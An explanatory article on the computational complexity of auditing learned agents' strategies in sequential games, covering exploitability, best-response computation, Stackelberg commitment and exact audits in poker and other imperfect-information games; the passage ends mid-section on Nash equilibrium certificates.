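# The computational complexity of auditing a learned agent's strategy in sequential games

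## Games, strategies and the questions an audit can ask

A sequential game, or extensive-form game, is a mathematical model of parties acting one after another, sometimes with luck involved and sometimes without seeing everything the others have done. Examples include poker, chess and a police patrol that a burglar tries to predict. Computer programs learn such games largely by playing them many times, which produces a strategy that nobody designed by hand. An overseer, the person or body responsible for the program, will want to know how good that strategy is. Match results are a poor guide. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scoring against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit one opponent's quirks but remain exploitable themselves. An audit instead compares the strategy with a mathematical optimum. The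 choice of optimum and the amount of computing needed to find it depend on the game and on what the overseer wants to know.

### Trees, information and strategies

The model is a tree of positions, with play starting at the root. At each node, either a player picks a branch or chance picks one with fixed probabilities, as when someone deals a card. At each leaf, the game ends and every player receives a payoff. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss.

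Hidden information is represented by information sets, which are groups of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Conitzer's lecture slides, *Extensive-form games*, illustrate this with a miniature poker game. Chance deals player 1 a King or a Jack with equal probability, and only player 1 sees the card. Player 1 raises or checks, and player 2 then calls or folds. If player 2 folds, player 1 wins one chip whatever the card. If player 2 calls, player 1 wins with the King and loses with the Jack, and the stake is one chip after a check or two after a raise. Player 2 moves at four nodes of the game tree but has only two information sets, "after a raise" and "after a check", and must behave the same way at both nodes in each set.

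Most of the theory assumes perfect recall, which means that no player forgets what they observed or did earlier. Formally, every path to a player's information set has the same most recent earlier information set and action for that player (Kroer 2022, *Lecture Note 6*). A bridge partnership treated as a single player lacks perfect recall, because that player sees one hand, then the other, and has to forget the first.

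A pure strategy names one action for each of a player's information sets, including those that play may never reach. A player with *d* information sets and *A* actions at each has *A* to the power *d* pure strategies, so 20 information sets with three actions each give about 3.5 billion. A behavioural strategy is a probability distribution over actions at each information set, and it needs only one short list of numbers per set. Under perfect recall, a player loses nothing by randomising separately at each decision rather than choosing a complete plan at random before the game. A neural network that takes in what a player has seen and outputs action probabilities is also a behavioural strategy, stored as weights rather than as a table.

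### Best responses and exploitability

Let $u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ stand for player 1's expected payoff when the players use behavioural strategies $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and let player 1 be the agent under audit. A best response to $\sigma_2$ is a strategy that earns the most against it, and the agent's gap against that opponent is

$$\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2) - u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

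A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies for which both players' gaps are zero.

The gap depends on the opponent. To remove that dependence in a zero-sum game, suppose that the opponent knows the agent's strategy and does the worst possible thing to it. The agent is then sure of $\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ and no more. The highest such guarantee that any strategy offers is the value of the game, $v$, and exploitability is the shortfall from it:

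$$e(\sigma_1) = v - \min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2).$$

$v$ is a natural benchmark because, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, player 2 also has a strategy that holds player 1 to $v$. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are those with zero exploitability.

In the miniature poker game, $v$ is one third of a chip. Player 1 guarantees this by always raising with the King and bluffing with the Jack one time in three. An agent that never bluffs raises with the King and checks with the Jack. Against an opponent who calls everything, it earns half a chip per hand, the most any strategy can earn. But an opponent who folds to every raise and calls every check cuts its earnings to zero, so its exploitability is one third of a chip, the whole value of the game. The equilibrium strategy is unexploitable, but against the opponent who calls everything it earns only a third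 of a chip, a sixth of a chip less than the agent that never bluffs.

The same tension between profit and risk appears at larger scale in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game that researchers use as a test bed. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) computed hedged strategies for this game, tuned to an opponent who follows a known flawed pattern with weight one half and is otherwise free to do anything. They compared these with the full best response, the strategy that earns the most against the known opponent. Against one opponent whose errors were spread thinly over many decisions, the hedged strategy captured 46% of the full best response's gain and was 6% as exploitable.

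Published exploitability figures do not all use the same formula. Li and Huang score a single strategy, as above. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, score an agent that plays both seats, by taking the average shortfall over the two:

$$\tfrac12\Big[\max_{\sigma_1'} u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2) - \min_{\sigma_2'} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')\Big].$$

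The value $v$ cancels because it appears with a plus sign in one seat's shortfall and a minus sign in the other's. This is convenient. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) notes that finding $v$ is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy, whereas computing the average requires only two best responses.

Timbers and colleagues also point out that exploitability measures the size of the worst loss but not how hard an opponent would have to work to inflict it. A strong chess program with one fatal line of play and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, although the first is a much better player.

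### What commitment is worth

So far the opponent has either played a known strategy or been an adversary. Many opponents instead pursue their own payoffs and react to what they expect the agent to do. Conitzer's slides illustrate this with a game in which two players choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
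| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The row player gets one more from Up than from Down in either column. The column player can work this out and responds with Left, so the row player gets 2 in the only equilibrium.

Suppose instead that the row player (the leader) publicly commits to a strategy before the column player (the follower) chooses. If the leader commits to Down, the follower prefers Right (1 against 0), and the leader gets 3. The leader can do better by randomizing. If the leader plays Up with probability $p$, the follower expects $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so it is willing to play Right as long as $p$ is at most $1/2$. The leader's expected payoff is then $4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p$, which reaches its maximum of 3.5 at $p = 1/2$.

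When the leader plays Up exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent and, under the usual definition, chooses the action that is better for the leader. This tie-breaking rule matters little here, because a leader who plays Up 49% of the time makes Right strictly better for the follower and still gets 3.49.

The announcement has to be binding. If the leader only promises to play Down, she will be tempted to switch to Up once the follower has chosen Right, and a follower who foresees this will play Left. The leader also has to announce the mix itself rather than the result of the coin toss, because a follower who knows the result will react to it, and the leader will never get more than 3.

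Formally, an optimal commitment solves

$$\max_{\sigma_1}\ \max_{\sigma_2 \in BR(\sigma_1)} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2),$$

where $BR(\sigma_1)$ is the set of the follower's best responses, judged by the follower's own payoffs. The solution is also known as a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the economist who modelled a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, carry the definition over to game trees, where the leader commits to a probability distribution at every one of its decision points, including responses to events that may never happen.

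Committing to a pure strategy can hurt a player. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, an opponent who hears a player announce Rock can win with Paper. Being able to commit to a mixed strategy never hurts the leader, provided the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains that the leader can always announce its strategy from an equilibrium of the game without commitment. The follower's equilibrium strategy is then still a best response, so the leader does at least as well as in that equilibrium.

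*Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) lists several practical uses of these games, beginning with a system that has scheduled vehicle checkpoints and canine patrols at Los Angeles International Airport since 2007. The airport police are the leader, and the follower is a would-be attacker who watches the patrols for some weeks.

### Three questions about one agent

An overseer can therefore ask three questions about the same strategy: whether it is a best response to an opponent whose behaviour is known, how much a worst-case opponent can gain against it, and whether it is the best strategy the agent could have committed to. A best-response audit answers either of the first two by holding one side's strategy fixed, computing the other side's best response, and reporting the payoff gap. A commitment audit answers the third by looking for another announced strategy that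 would have given the agent a higher payoff.

In a zero-sum game, the worst-case question and the commitment question have the same answer. A follower who maximises its own payoff also minimises the leader's, so the inner part of the commitment formula becomes $\min_{\sigma_2} u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$, and the leader maximises its guaranteed payoff. The tie-breaking rule also doesn't matter, because all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (2022) proves that the best behavioural commitment in a zero-sum game tree gives the leader its guaranteed value. A zero-sum strategy is an optimal commitment exactly when its exploitability is zero, so a single audit covers both questions.

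Once the players' interests are only partly opposed, the answers separate. These are the row player's figures in the two-by-two game:

| Strategy | Payoff against Right | Guaranteed payoff | Payoff when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Down | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Even mix | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Up is the best response to Right and also has the highest guaranteed payoff, but the even mix is the best commitment. If the agent plays the even mix against Right, a best-response audit will show a gap of 0.5, which the overseer may take for a defect. The agent gives up that 0.5 to keep the column player on Right. If the overseer retrains the agent to play Up and the column player notices, the column player will move to Left and the agent's payoff will fall from 3.5 to 2.

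Each question requires different knowledge to answer. Checking the agent against a known opponent requires knowing how that opponent plays, but Rudolph and colleagues remark that a realistic distribution of opponents may take too many resources to specify, or may not exist. The worst-case question requires only the rules and the agent's own payoffs, which is a large part of its appeal, but outside zero-sum games it tests the agent against an opponent willing to hurt itself to harm the agent. A commitment audit also requires the follower's payoffs and some reason to think that the follower observes the strategy. Letchford notes that researchers have doubted this assumption even for airport patrols, since an attacker's surveillance may fail or only partly succeed.

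### How to measure difficulty

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning within a fixed power of the input length. NP contains those in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those in which every no answer has such a proof.

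An auditor might ask whether some opponent can hold the agent below a payoff of *t*. This question is in NP if the opponent's strategy is short to write down and the agent's payoff against it is quick to calculate, because the strategy then proves that the answer is yes. Whether the agent guarantees at least *t* is the complementary question, so it is in coNP under the same conditions. One damaging opponent refutes the guarantee, but there may be no equally short proof that the guarantee holds. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of P, NP and coNP.

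Researchers use reductions to show that a problem is hard. A reduction is a fast procedure that translates any instance of a known hard problem into an instance of the new one, so a fast algorithm for the new problem would also give a fast algorithm for the old one. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it this way, and PSPACE-hard if every problem in PSPACE does. Finding the optimal commitment in a sequential game is NP-hard in many settings.

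Such results concern the worst instances and rest on the assumption that P and NP differ. Most researchers believe this, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971, as Maier (2026) writes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI proved an algebraic analogue, Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this conjecture as long considered a warm-up for P versus NP, which remains open.

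Some problems that are hard to solve exactly are still easy to approximate well. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) takes an input and an error tolerance ε and returns an answer within ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. Bošanský and colleagues construct one for a class of commitment problems that are NP-hard to solve exactly.

These definitions all refer to "the input", which is ambiguous for games. If the input is the whole tree, written out node by node, several audits run in polynomial time. But people usually specify a game by its rules, and a few lines of rules can produce an enormous tree. In phantom tic-tac-toe, the players mark a three-by-three board without seeing each other's marks, and a player who tries an occupied square picks another. Rudolph and colleagues count 19.93 billion states and 5.99 million information sets in this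 game. Their software still computes exact exploitability for it, and for four games of similar difficulty, in roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

Such methods soon become impractical for poker. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, at about 10^14 decision points and call computing exact exploitability there barely feasible. Letting players choose their bet sizes adds perhaps a sentence to the rules but raises the count to about 10^160. An algorithm that visits each decision point once is efficient relative to the size of the game tree, but at a billion billion points a second it would still need about 10^142 seconds. Its running time is exponential in the length of the rules, and for some games with short descriptions, computing a best response is provably hard.

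## Computing a best response by searching the whole game tree

A best-response audit computes the highest payoff that one player can earn against the other's fixed strategy. If the game tree is small enough to search in full, a computer can find this payoff exactly, in time proportional to the size of the tree. The method is short, and most of the research has gone into running it on larger games. The results have repeatedly contradicted conclusions drawn from test matches.

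### From the leaves to the root

Player 1 is again the agent under audit, and player 2 is the responder. Once the auditor fixes the agent's strategy, the agent's moves occur with known probabilities, as card deals do, and only the responder still has decisions to make.

The algorithm works down the tree from the root. For each leaf $z$, it multiplies the chance probabilities and the agent's action probabilities along the path to $z$. The product, $r(z)$, leaves out the responder's moves, so it is the probability of reaching $z$ if the responder always chooses the actions that lead there. Multiplying $r(z)$ by the responder's payoff $u_2(z)$ gives the leaf's weighted payoff.

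The computer then works back up. For each information set $I$ of the responder and each action $a$ available there, it computes

$$V(I,a)=\sum_{z\in Z(I,a)} r(z)\,u_2(z)+\sum_{I'\in C(I,a)}V(I'),\qquad V(I)=\max_a V(I,a).$$

Here $Z(I,a)$ contains the leaves that can follow $a$ without another decision by the responder, and $C(I,a)$ contains the responder's next information sets after $a$. At the responder's last decisions there are no next sets, so $V(I,a)$ is a sum of weighted payoffs. The computer records the best action at each of these sets, moves up to the decisions before them, and continues to the root. There it adds the values of the responder's first information sets to the weighted payoffs of any leaves that end the game before the responder acts. The total is the best response's expected payoff, and the recorded actions form a best response. This best response never randomises,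 because the computer records one action per information set. *Time and Space* (Burch, 2017) gives essentially this recursion.

Perfect recall allows the computer to work upwards. If the responder never forgets anything, every path into $I$ contains the same earlier actions by the responder. The responder's own probability of reaching $I$ is therefore a common factor in the value of every action at $I$, so the computer can choose the best action there before it knows what the responder does higher up. Perfect recall also means that each information set has at most one predecessor, so its value enters only one sum. Every leaf and every action contributes once, so the total work is linear in the size of the tree. For the player with 20 information sets and three actions at each, the computer compares 60 action values instead of billions of pure strategies.

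Suppose the responder chooses Left or Right and then forgets which. Both paths lead into the same information set, and the best action there may depend on the forgotten choice. The best first choice also depends on the later action, so the computer cannot settle either decision before the other.

### A bluffing game

Burch uses a small poker game to show why good players bluff. Each player antes one chip. The agent holds High or Low with equal chance, and the responder holds a card ranked between the two. The agent always bets one more chip with High, and bets with Low with probability $b$. If the agent checks with Low, the responder wins the agent's ante. If the agent bets, the responder can fold and lose one chip, or call and either win two chips against Low or lose two against High. The table lists the five leaves of the game tree.

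| Agent's card and the play | $r(z)$ | Responder's payoff | Weighted payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, bet, fold | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| High, bet, call | 1/2 | −2 | −1 |
| Low, bet, fold | *b*/2 | −1 | −*b*/2 |
| Low, bet, call | *b*/2 | 2 | *b* |
| Low, check | (1 − *b*)/2 | 1 | (1 − *b*)/2 |

The responder has a single information set, "after a bet". Folding there is worth $-\tfrac12-\tfrac b2$ and calling is worth $-1+b$, so calling is better when $b$ exceeds 1/3. Adding the last row, where the responder has no decision, gives the responder $-b$ in total from folding and $\tfrac b2-\tfrac12$ from calling. The game is zero-sum, so the agent's guaranteed payoff is

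$$\min\left(b,\ \tfrac12-\tfrac b2\right).$$

The first term rises with $b$ and the second falls. They meet at $b=1/3$, where the guarantee reaches its maximum of 1/3, the value of the game. If the agent never bluffs, the responder folds to every bet, and if the agent always bluffs, the responder calls every bet. The guarantee is zero in both cases, so both strategies have an exploitability of 1/3. Near the optimum, bluffing ten percentage points too rarely lowers the guarantee by a tenth of a chip per hand, and bluffing ten points too often lowers it by half as much.

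The game also shows why the computer has to choose one action per information set rather than one per node. A program that chose separately at each node would fold against High and call against Low, which a real responder could do only by seeing the agent's card. At $b=1/3$, it would calculate that the agent loses a sixth of a chip per hand and report an exploitability of half a chip, when the strategy's true exploitability is zero.

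An agent with zero exploitability can still play badly in rare positions. Burch points out that an equilibrium strategy need not make the best choices at information sets that the opponent's equilibrium play never reaches. If the opponent reaches one of these by mistake, the agent still gets at least the value of the game, but it may not gain as much from the mistake as it could.

### Searching limit Texas hold'em

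In two-player limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages between four rounds of betting. The game has 9.17 × 10^17 states. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, calculated that a computer examining three billion states per second would need ten years to visit them all. They computed exact best responses in about a day by reorganising the computation.

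The largest speedup came from searching a smaller tree of public states. A public state contains everything that both players know, which in poker means the bets and the face-up cards. In each public state, the responder may hold any of up to 1,326 hands. The conventional method looks up the agent's strategy separately for each hand, although the agent cannot see the responder's hand and so plays the same way against all of them. The new program looks up the strategy once per public state. It passes down the tree a list of probabilities, one for each hand the agent might hold, and returns a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. At the responder's decisions, it picks the best action for each hand. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the computation about 110 times faster, because looking up a strategy that fills many gigabytes is slow.

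They also found a faster way to score the end of a hand. Comparing each of the responder's *n* possible hands with each of the agent's takes about *n*² steps. But the winner depends only on which hand ranks higher, so the program sorts the hands by strength and goes through them once, keeping running totals of the probability that the agent's hand is weaker, equal or stronger. The players cannot hold the same card, so the program subtracts the agent's hands that share a card with the responder's, then adds back the one hand it subtracted twice. This version ran 7.7 times faster and gave identical values.

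The search can also use the symmetry between suits. Until the public cards make a particular suit useful, a two of hearts is worth the same as a two of spades. Keeping one representative of each group of equivalent deals makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The result is exact only if the agent plays equivalent hands identically, which an auditor would have to check for a neural network that wasn't designed to do so.

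Finally, the program splits the tree at the second betting round into 24,570 subgames that processors can solve independently. Each subgame takes about four and a half minutes, for a total of 76 CPU-days, or just over a day on 72 processors.

With the developers' cooperation, Johanson and colleagues then measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Wins and losses are given in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. A program that always folds loses 750 on average, because it gives up half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other. A strong professional aims to win at least 50.

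| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Four programs finished within ten units of the top-ranked program, Rockhopper, in head-to-head play, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399. PULPO won the competition's other event, which rewarded total winnings against the whole field, but a perfect opponent could win more than half as much from it as from a program that always folds. Exploitability is an upper limit on a program's losses, not a forecast of them. Johanson and colleagues think an opponent would be unlikely to win even the 135 available against the best program without knowing its complete strategy in advance.

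### What training in a simplified game does

Limit hold'em was too large to solve in 2010, so most developers solved a smaller "abstract" game instead. They grouped hands of similar strength into buckets, made the program play every hand in a bucket the same way, and computed a near-equilibrium of the resulting game. They then used that strategy in the full game and hoped the simplification had not weakened it much, which they had no way to check until 2011.

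In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of forming buckets, and with all four, larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies, with diminishing returns. Experiments in toy poker games had shown that a finer set of buckets can produce a more exploitable strategy, but this worry turned out to be mostly unfounded in limit hold'em.

The usual training method was counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program plays against itself many times and shifts, at each information set, towards actions that would have done better so far. As training went on, exploitability kept falling in the abstract game, but in real poker it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. A developer who measured it only in the abstract game would have missed the rise. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) reports one such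 run, in which exploitability in the real game reached a low of 277 after 45 minutes and then climbed to 305.

The 2012 paper also shows that the buckets were not the main cause of the agent's exploitability. Its method, CFR-BR, restricts only the agent to buckets and trains it against an opponent that sees the full game and plays best responses in most of it. With the same buckets, the agent's exploitability fell from 305 to 93. With a different set of buckets of about the same total size, it fell from 289 to 61. Even a strategy with only three buckets per round, small enough to fit on a floppy disk, had an exploitability of 176, lower than that of five of the seven competition programs in the table.

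These safer strategies still lost to the ones they improved on, by about 25 units per game with the first set of buckets and 18 with the second. The theory predicts this, since an equilibrium of the abstract game cannot lose to any other strategy that uses the same buckets. An overseer who chose between the two strategies by playing them against each other would have picked the one that was more than three times as exploitable.

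Developers had trained some of the programs measured in 2011 with altered payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for winning, to make them play more aggressively against weak opponents. They expected this to make the programs more exploitable, but in one abstraction the bonus lowered exploitability from 267 to 261. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the altered payoffs may hide some of the errors that bucketing introduces, but leave the question open.

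### Solving limit hold'em

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented a nearly unexploitable strategy for the whole game, computed without grouping hands into buckets. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) give the details in an extended version. The program, Cepheus, used a faster variant of CFR called CFR+ and ran for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers. The accelerated best-response method then measured the strategy's exploitability at 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game.

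Bowling and colleagues call heads-up limit hold'em "essentially" solved because the remaining error is too small to detect in a lifetime of play. They imagine someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The standard deviation of a single hand's result is about five big blinds, so a strategy with an exploitability of one thousandth of a big blind per hand would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of being ahead at the end.

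The same two best responses also give bounds on the value of the game. For any pair of strategies,

$$\min_{\sigma_2'}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2')\ \le\ v\ \le\ \max_{\sigma_1'}u_1(\sigma_1',\sigma_2),$$

and the gap between the two ends is twice the average exploitability. For Cepheus, the bounds put the dealer's advantage between 87.7 and 89.7 units per game, which proved the common belief that the dealer's seat is the better one. An auditor who cannot compute $v$ directly can therefore still pin it down closely, given a strong strategy for each seat.

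Checking the solution took far less computation than finding it. The search took 900 core-years, more than 4,000 times the 76 CPU-days that a best-response calculation of the 2011 kind takes. This ratio is approximate because the machines differed and the 900 core-years include some wasted work. CFR normally returns the average of all the strategies it passes through. The team computed that average too, but discarded it after measuring its exploitability and finding it higher than the final strategy's.

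Cepheus also made it possible to test older programs against a nearly perfect opponent.

| Program | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessor but was much more exploitable. Its developers had solved the abstract game in separate fragments, which allowed finer buckets but gave no guarantee about the whole. The 2011 and 2012 programs performed about equally well against Cepheus, although one was nearly three times as exploitable as the other. Cepheus plays safely and doesn't look for an opponent's weaknesses, so a program can have large weaknesses and still lose little to it. Measuring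 these small losses took a million pairs of games per program, with each deal played twice and the seats swapped. An ordinary match of 100,000 games would have had a margin of error of 31 units, more than any loss in the table.

PsOpti4, an older program, has no exploitability figure because it took too long to choose its moves. An exact audit requires the agent's action probabilities at every information set, so auditing an agent that is slow to choose each move can take too long even when the game tree is small enough to search.

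### Exact audits of neural networks

The poker programs stored their strategies as tables. With a neural network, the auditor first has to build the table by visiting every information set, giving the network the observations a player would have there, and recording the action probabilities. *NashDreamer* (2026) does this for agents that learn a model of the game and train partly inside it. It then searches the tree of the true game rather than the learned model, which gives an exact result for the recorded table and means that errors in the model cannot make the agent's score look better than it should.

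Until recently, researchers mostly ran such audits on very small games such as Leduc hold'em, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues argue that these games test the wrong skill, because an agent visits the same few situations repeatedly and can learn each one precisely, while in a large game it has to play well in situations it has never seen. They therefore wrote fast code that does the exact calculation for five games with thousands of times as many information sets. In Liar's Dice, players bid on the total number of dice showing a given face and can call each other's bluff. In Dark Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of a board without seeing each other's pieces. In the "abrupt" versions of Dark Hex and phantom tic-tac-toe, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn.

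| Game | States (billions) | Information sets (millions) | Seconds per best-response calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 0.24 | 15.7 | 11 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 | 6.0 | 27 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 | 23.3 | 27 |
| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 19.1 | 6.1 | 47 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 29.3 | 27.3 | 47 |

The times are for a 24-core processor with 256 GB of memory. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for research on such games, ran out of memory on all five.

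The speed comes from the sequence form, a compact way of writing strategies. It represents a strategy as a list with one entry for each action at each of a player's information sets. Each entry is the product of the player's own probabilities for that action and for the player's earlier actions leading to it. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists, player 1's expected payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs weighted by chance probabilities. Multiplying $A$ by the fixed player's list replaces weighting the leaves, and the program then works up through the responder's information sets, picking the best action at each. The lists and the matrix together are about a thousand times smaller than the game tree, and the program generates the entries of $A$ as it needs them instead of storing them.

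Rudolph and colleagues used these calculations to test the common belief that ordinary policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network towards actions that have led to good results, fail in games with hidden information. That belief had led researchers to develop more elaborate methods based on game theory. Across 7,000 training runs (5,250 to tune the settings and 1,750 to evaluate the best ones), the elaborate methods did not outperform the ordinary ones. One of them, PSRO, repeatedly trains new strategies against a mixture of its earlier ones. Its median exploitability across tuning settings was 1 in both versions of Dark Hex, which means that a best-responding opponent would win every game from either seat. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the five games are alike, and that other versions of the elaborate methods might do better.

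Rudolph and colleagues also played the trained agents against each other. The matches ranked the methods in much the same order as exploitability did, although head-to-head results can be hard to interpret in these games because strategies can beat each other in a circle, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The matches could not show how far even the winners were from optimal play, which matters when tuning an algorithm. The best results came from rewarding randomness with a weight between 0.05 and 0.2, but the default weights in seven popular software libraries are all 0.01 or less. The researchers suspect that earlier studies tuned the ordinary methods badly, and that relying on head-to-head results made good settings harder to find.

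For Dark Hex, they found a first-player strategy that never loses, and they confirmed this without computing a best response. They calculated that the strategy wins with probability 1 against an opponent who picks moves uniformly at random. Such an opponent plays every possible sequence of moves with nonzero probability, so no sequence of moves can beat the strategy. This check works only when a strategy achieves the best possible result every time.

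### Sums, averages and maxima

Papers also differ in how they combine the shortfalls of the two seats. Suppose an agent never bluffs in the first seat of the bluffing game and calls every bet in the second. Never bluffing guarantees 0, a shortfall of 1/3 from the value of the game. Calling every bet lets an opponent who never bluffs earn 1/2 instead of 1/3, a shortfall of 1/6. The agent's exploitability is 1/2 if defined as the sum of the shortfalls, 1/4 if defined as their average, and 1/3 if defined as the larger of the two.

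Researchers use the sum, the average and the maximum. OpenSpiel reports the sum under the name NashConv, and *StratFormer* (2026) halves it to get a figure per player. Johanson and colleagues average the two seats in their poker results. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* also use the average. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) takes the maximum. Rudolph and colleagues use the average in their main text, but the formula in their software appendix gives the sum.

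Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, note that even if the average gain available to *n* players is ε, a single player may be able to gain as much as *n* times ε.

Some papers measure how much each player could gain by switching strategy, instead of the shortfall from the value of the game. In a two-player zero-sum game, the two measures have the same total but can divide it differently between the players. When the two flawed strategies in the example play each other, the player who never bluffs earns 1/2 and cannot improve, while the player who calls everything could gain 1/2 by folding. Their shortfalls are 1/3 and 1/6, respectively. An auditor who looked only at the gains would blame only the calling strategy, although never bluffing has twice the shortfall.

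### Exact benchmarks in 2026

Exact exploitability has since become a common test for new training methods. *NashDreamer* uses Rudolph and colleagues' software for phantom tic-tac-toe. Fan and Farina's training method, which reduces the noise from randomly sampled future actions, lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives in medium-sized games. The two papers on algorithms designed by language models also score the strategies those algorithms produce with exact best responses.

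*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a game much harder to learn without making it much harder to audit. The method replaces each decision in a small card game with a walking task. To choose an action, a player must reach a particular square on a grid before time runs out, or forfeit the game. The players cannot see or affect each other while they walk, so an auditor can calculate how likely the agent is to end up on each square, treat these numbers as action probabilities in the original card game, and search that game's much smaller tree.

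Standard self-play did badly on these tasks. In a four-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game, exploitability stalled at about 4 to 6 when the squares were ten steps away. At twenty steps it stayed near 6, and the agents learned nothing useful. Starting training games from recorded mid-game positions substantially reduced exploitability.

Starting training games in the middle changes how likely each hidden situation is, so an agent can also learn the wrong game this way. Lanier and colleagues built a small game to demonstrate this. When every training game began from a recorded position, exploitability stayed above 0.7 even without the walking task. As with the poker buckets, the agent had learned to play a slightly different game well, and the audit revealed this because it used the original rules. Mixing in games from the normal start, and telling the agent which kind of game it was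 playing, largely solved the problem.

The walking-task approach works only when a large game reduces to a small one in this way. Most large games do not, so researchers evaluate agents by playing matches instead. Fan and Farina tested their method at no-limit Texas hold'em and Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game, by playing against strong existing programs. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of game environments, reports exploitability for some of its games. For others, including two-player Texas hold'em, it scores agents by their results against a fixed opponent that had half as much training. That opponent is not a best response, so a good score against it does not limit how much a better opponent could win. Training an opponent specifically to beat the agent can reveal weaknesses but cannot rule them out, so an auditor who wants a guarantee in a game too large to search in full has to prove bounds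 from part of the tree.

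## Proving a strategy near-optimal from part of the tree

Chess programs skip most of the game tree. Once a program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies because they cannot make the move any better. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) extends this idea to games with hidden information. Its certificates consist of a strategy for each player and enough of the game tree to prove both strategies near-optimal.

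### Cutting branches and bounding them

To build a certificate, the auditor picks some positions and cuts away everything below them. The remaining tree is called the trunk. Each cut position becomes a leaf with a lower and an upper bound on what player 1 could receive below it, instead of a payoff. The bounds can be crude. In chess they can always be a loss and a win, and in poker they follow from the number of chips the players can still bet.

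Let $\alpha(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ be player 1's expected payoff in the trunk if every cut branch pays its lower bound, and $\beta(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ the same if every cut branch pays its upper bound. For the agent's strategy $\sigma_1$ and any opponent strategy $\sigma_2$,

$$e(\sigma_1)\ \le\ \max_{\sigma_1'}\beta(\sigma_1',\sigma_2)\ -\ \min_{\sigma_2'}\alpha(\sigma_1,\sigma_2').$$

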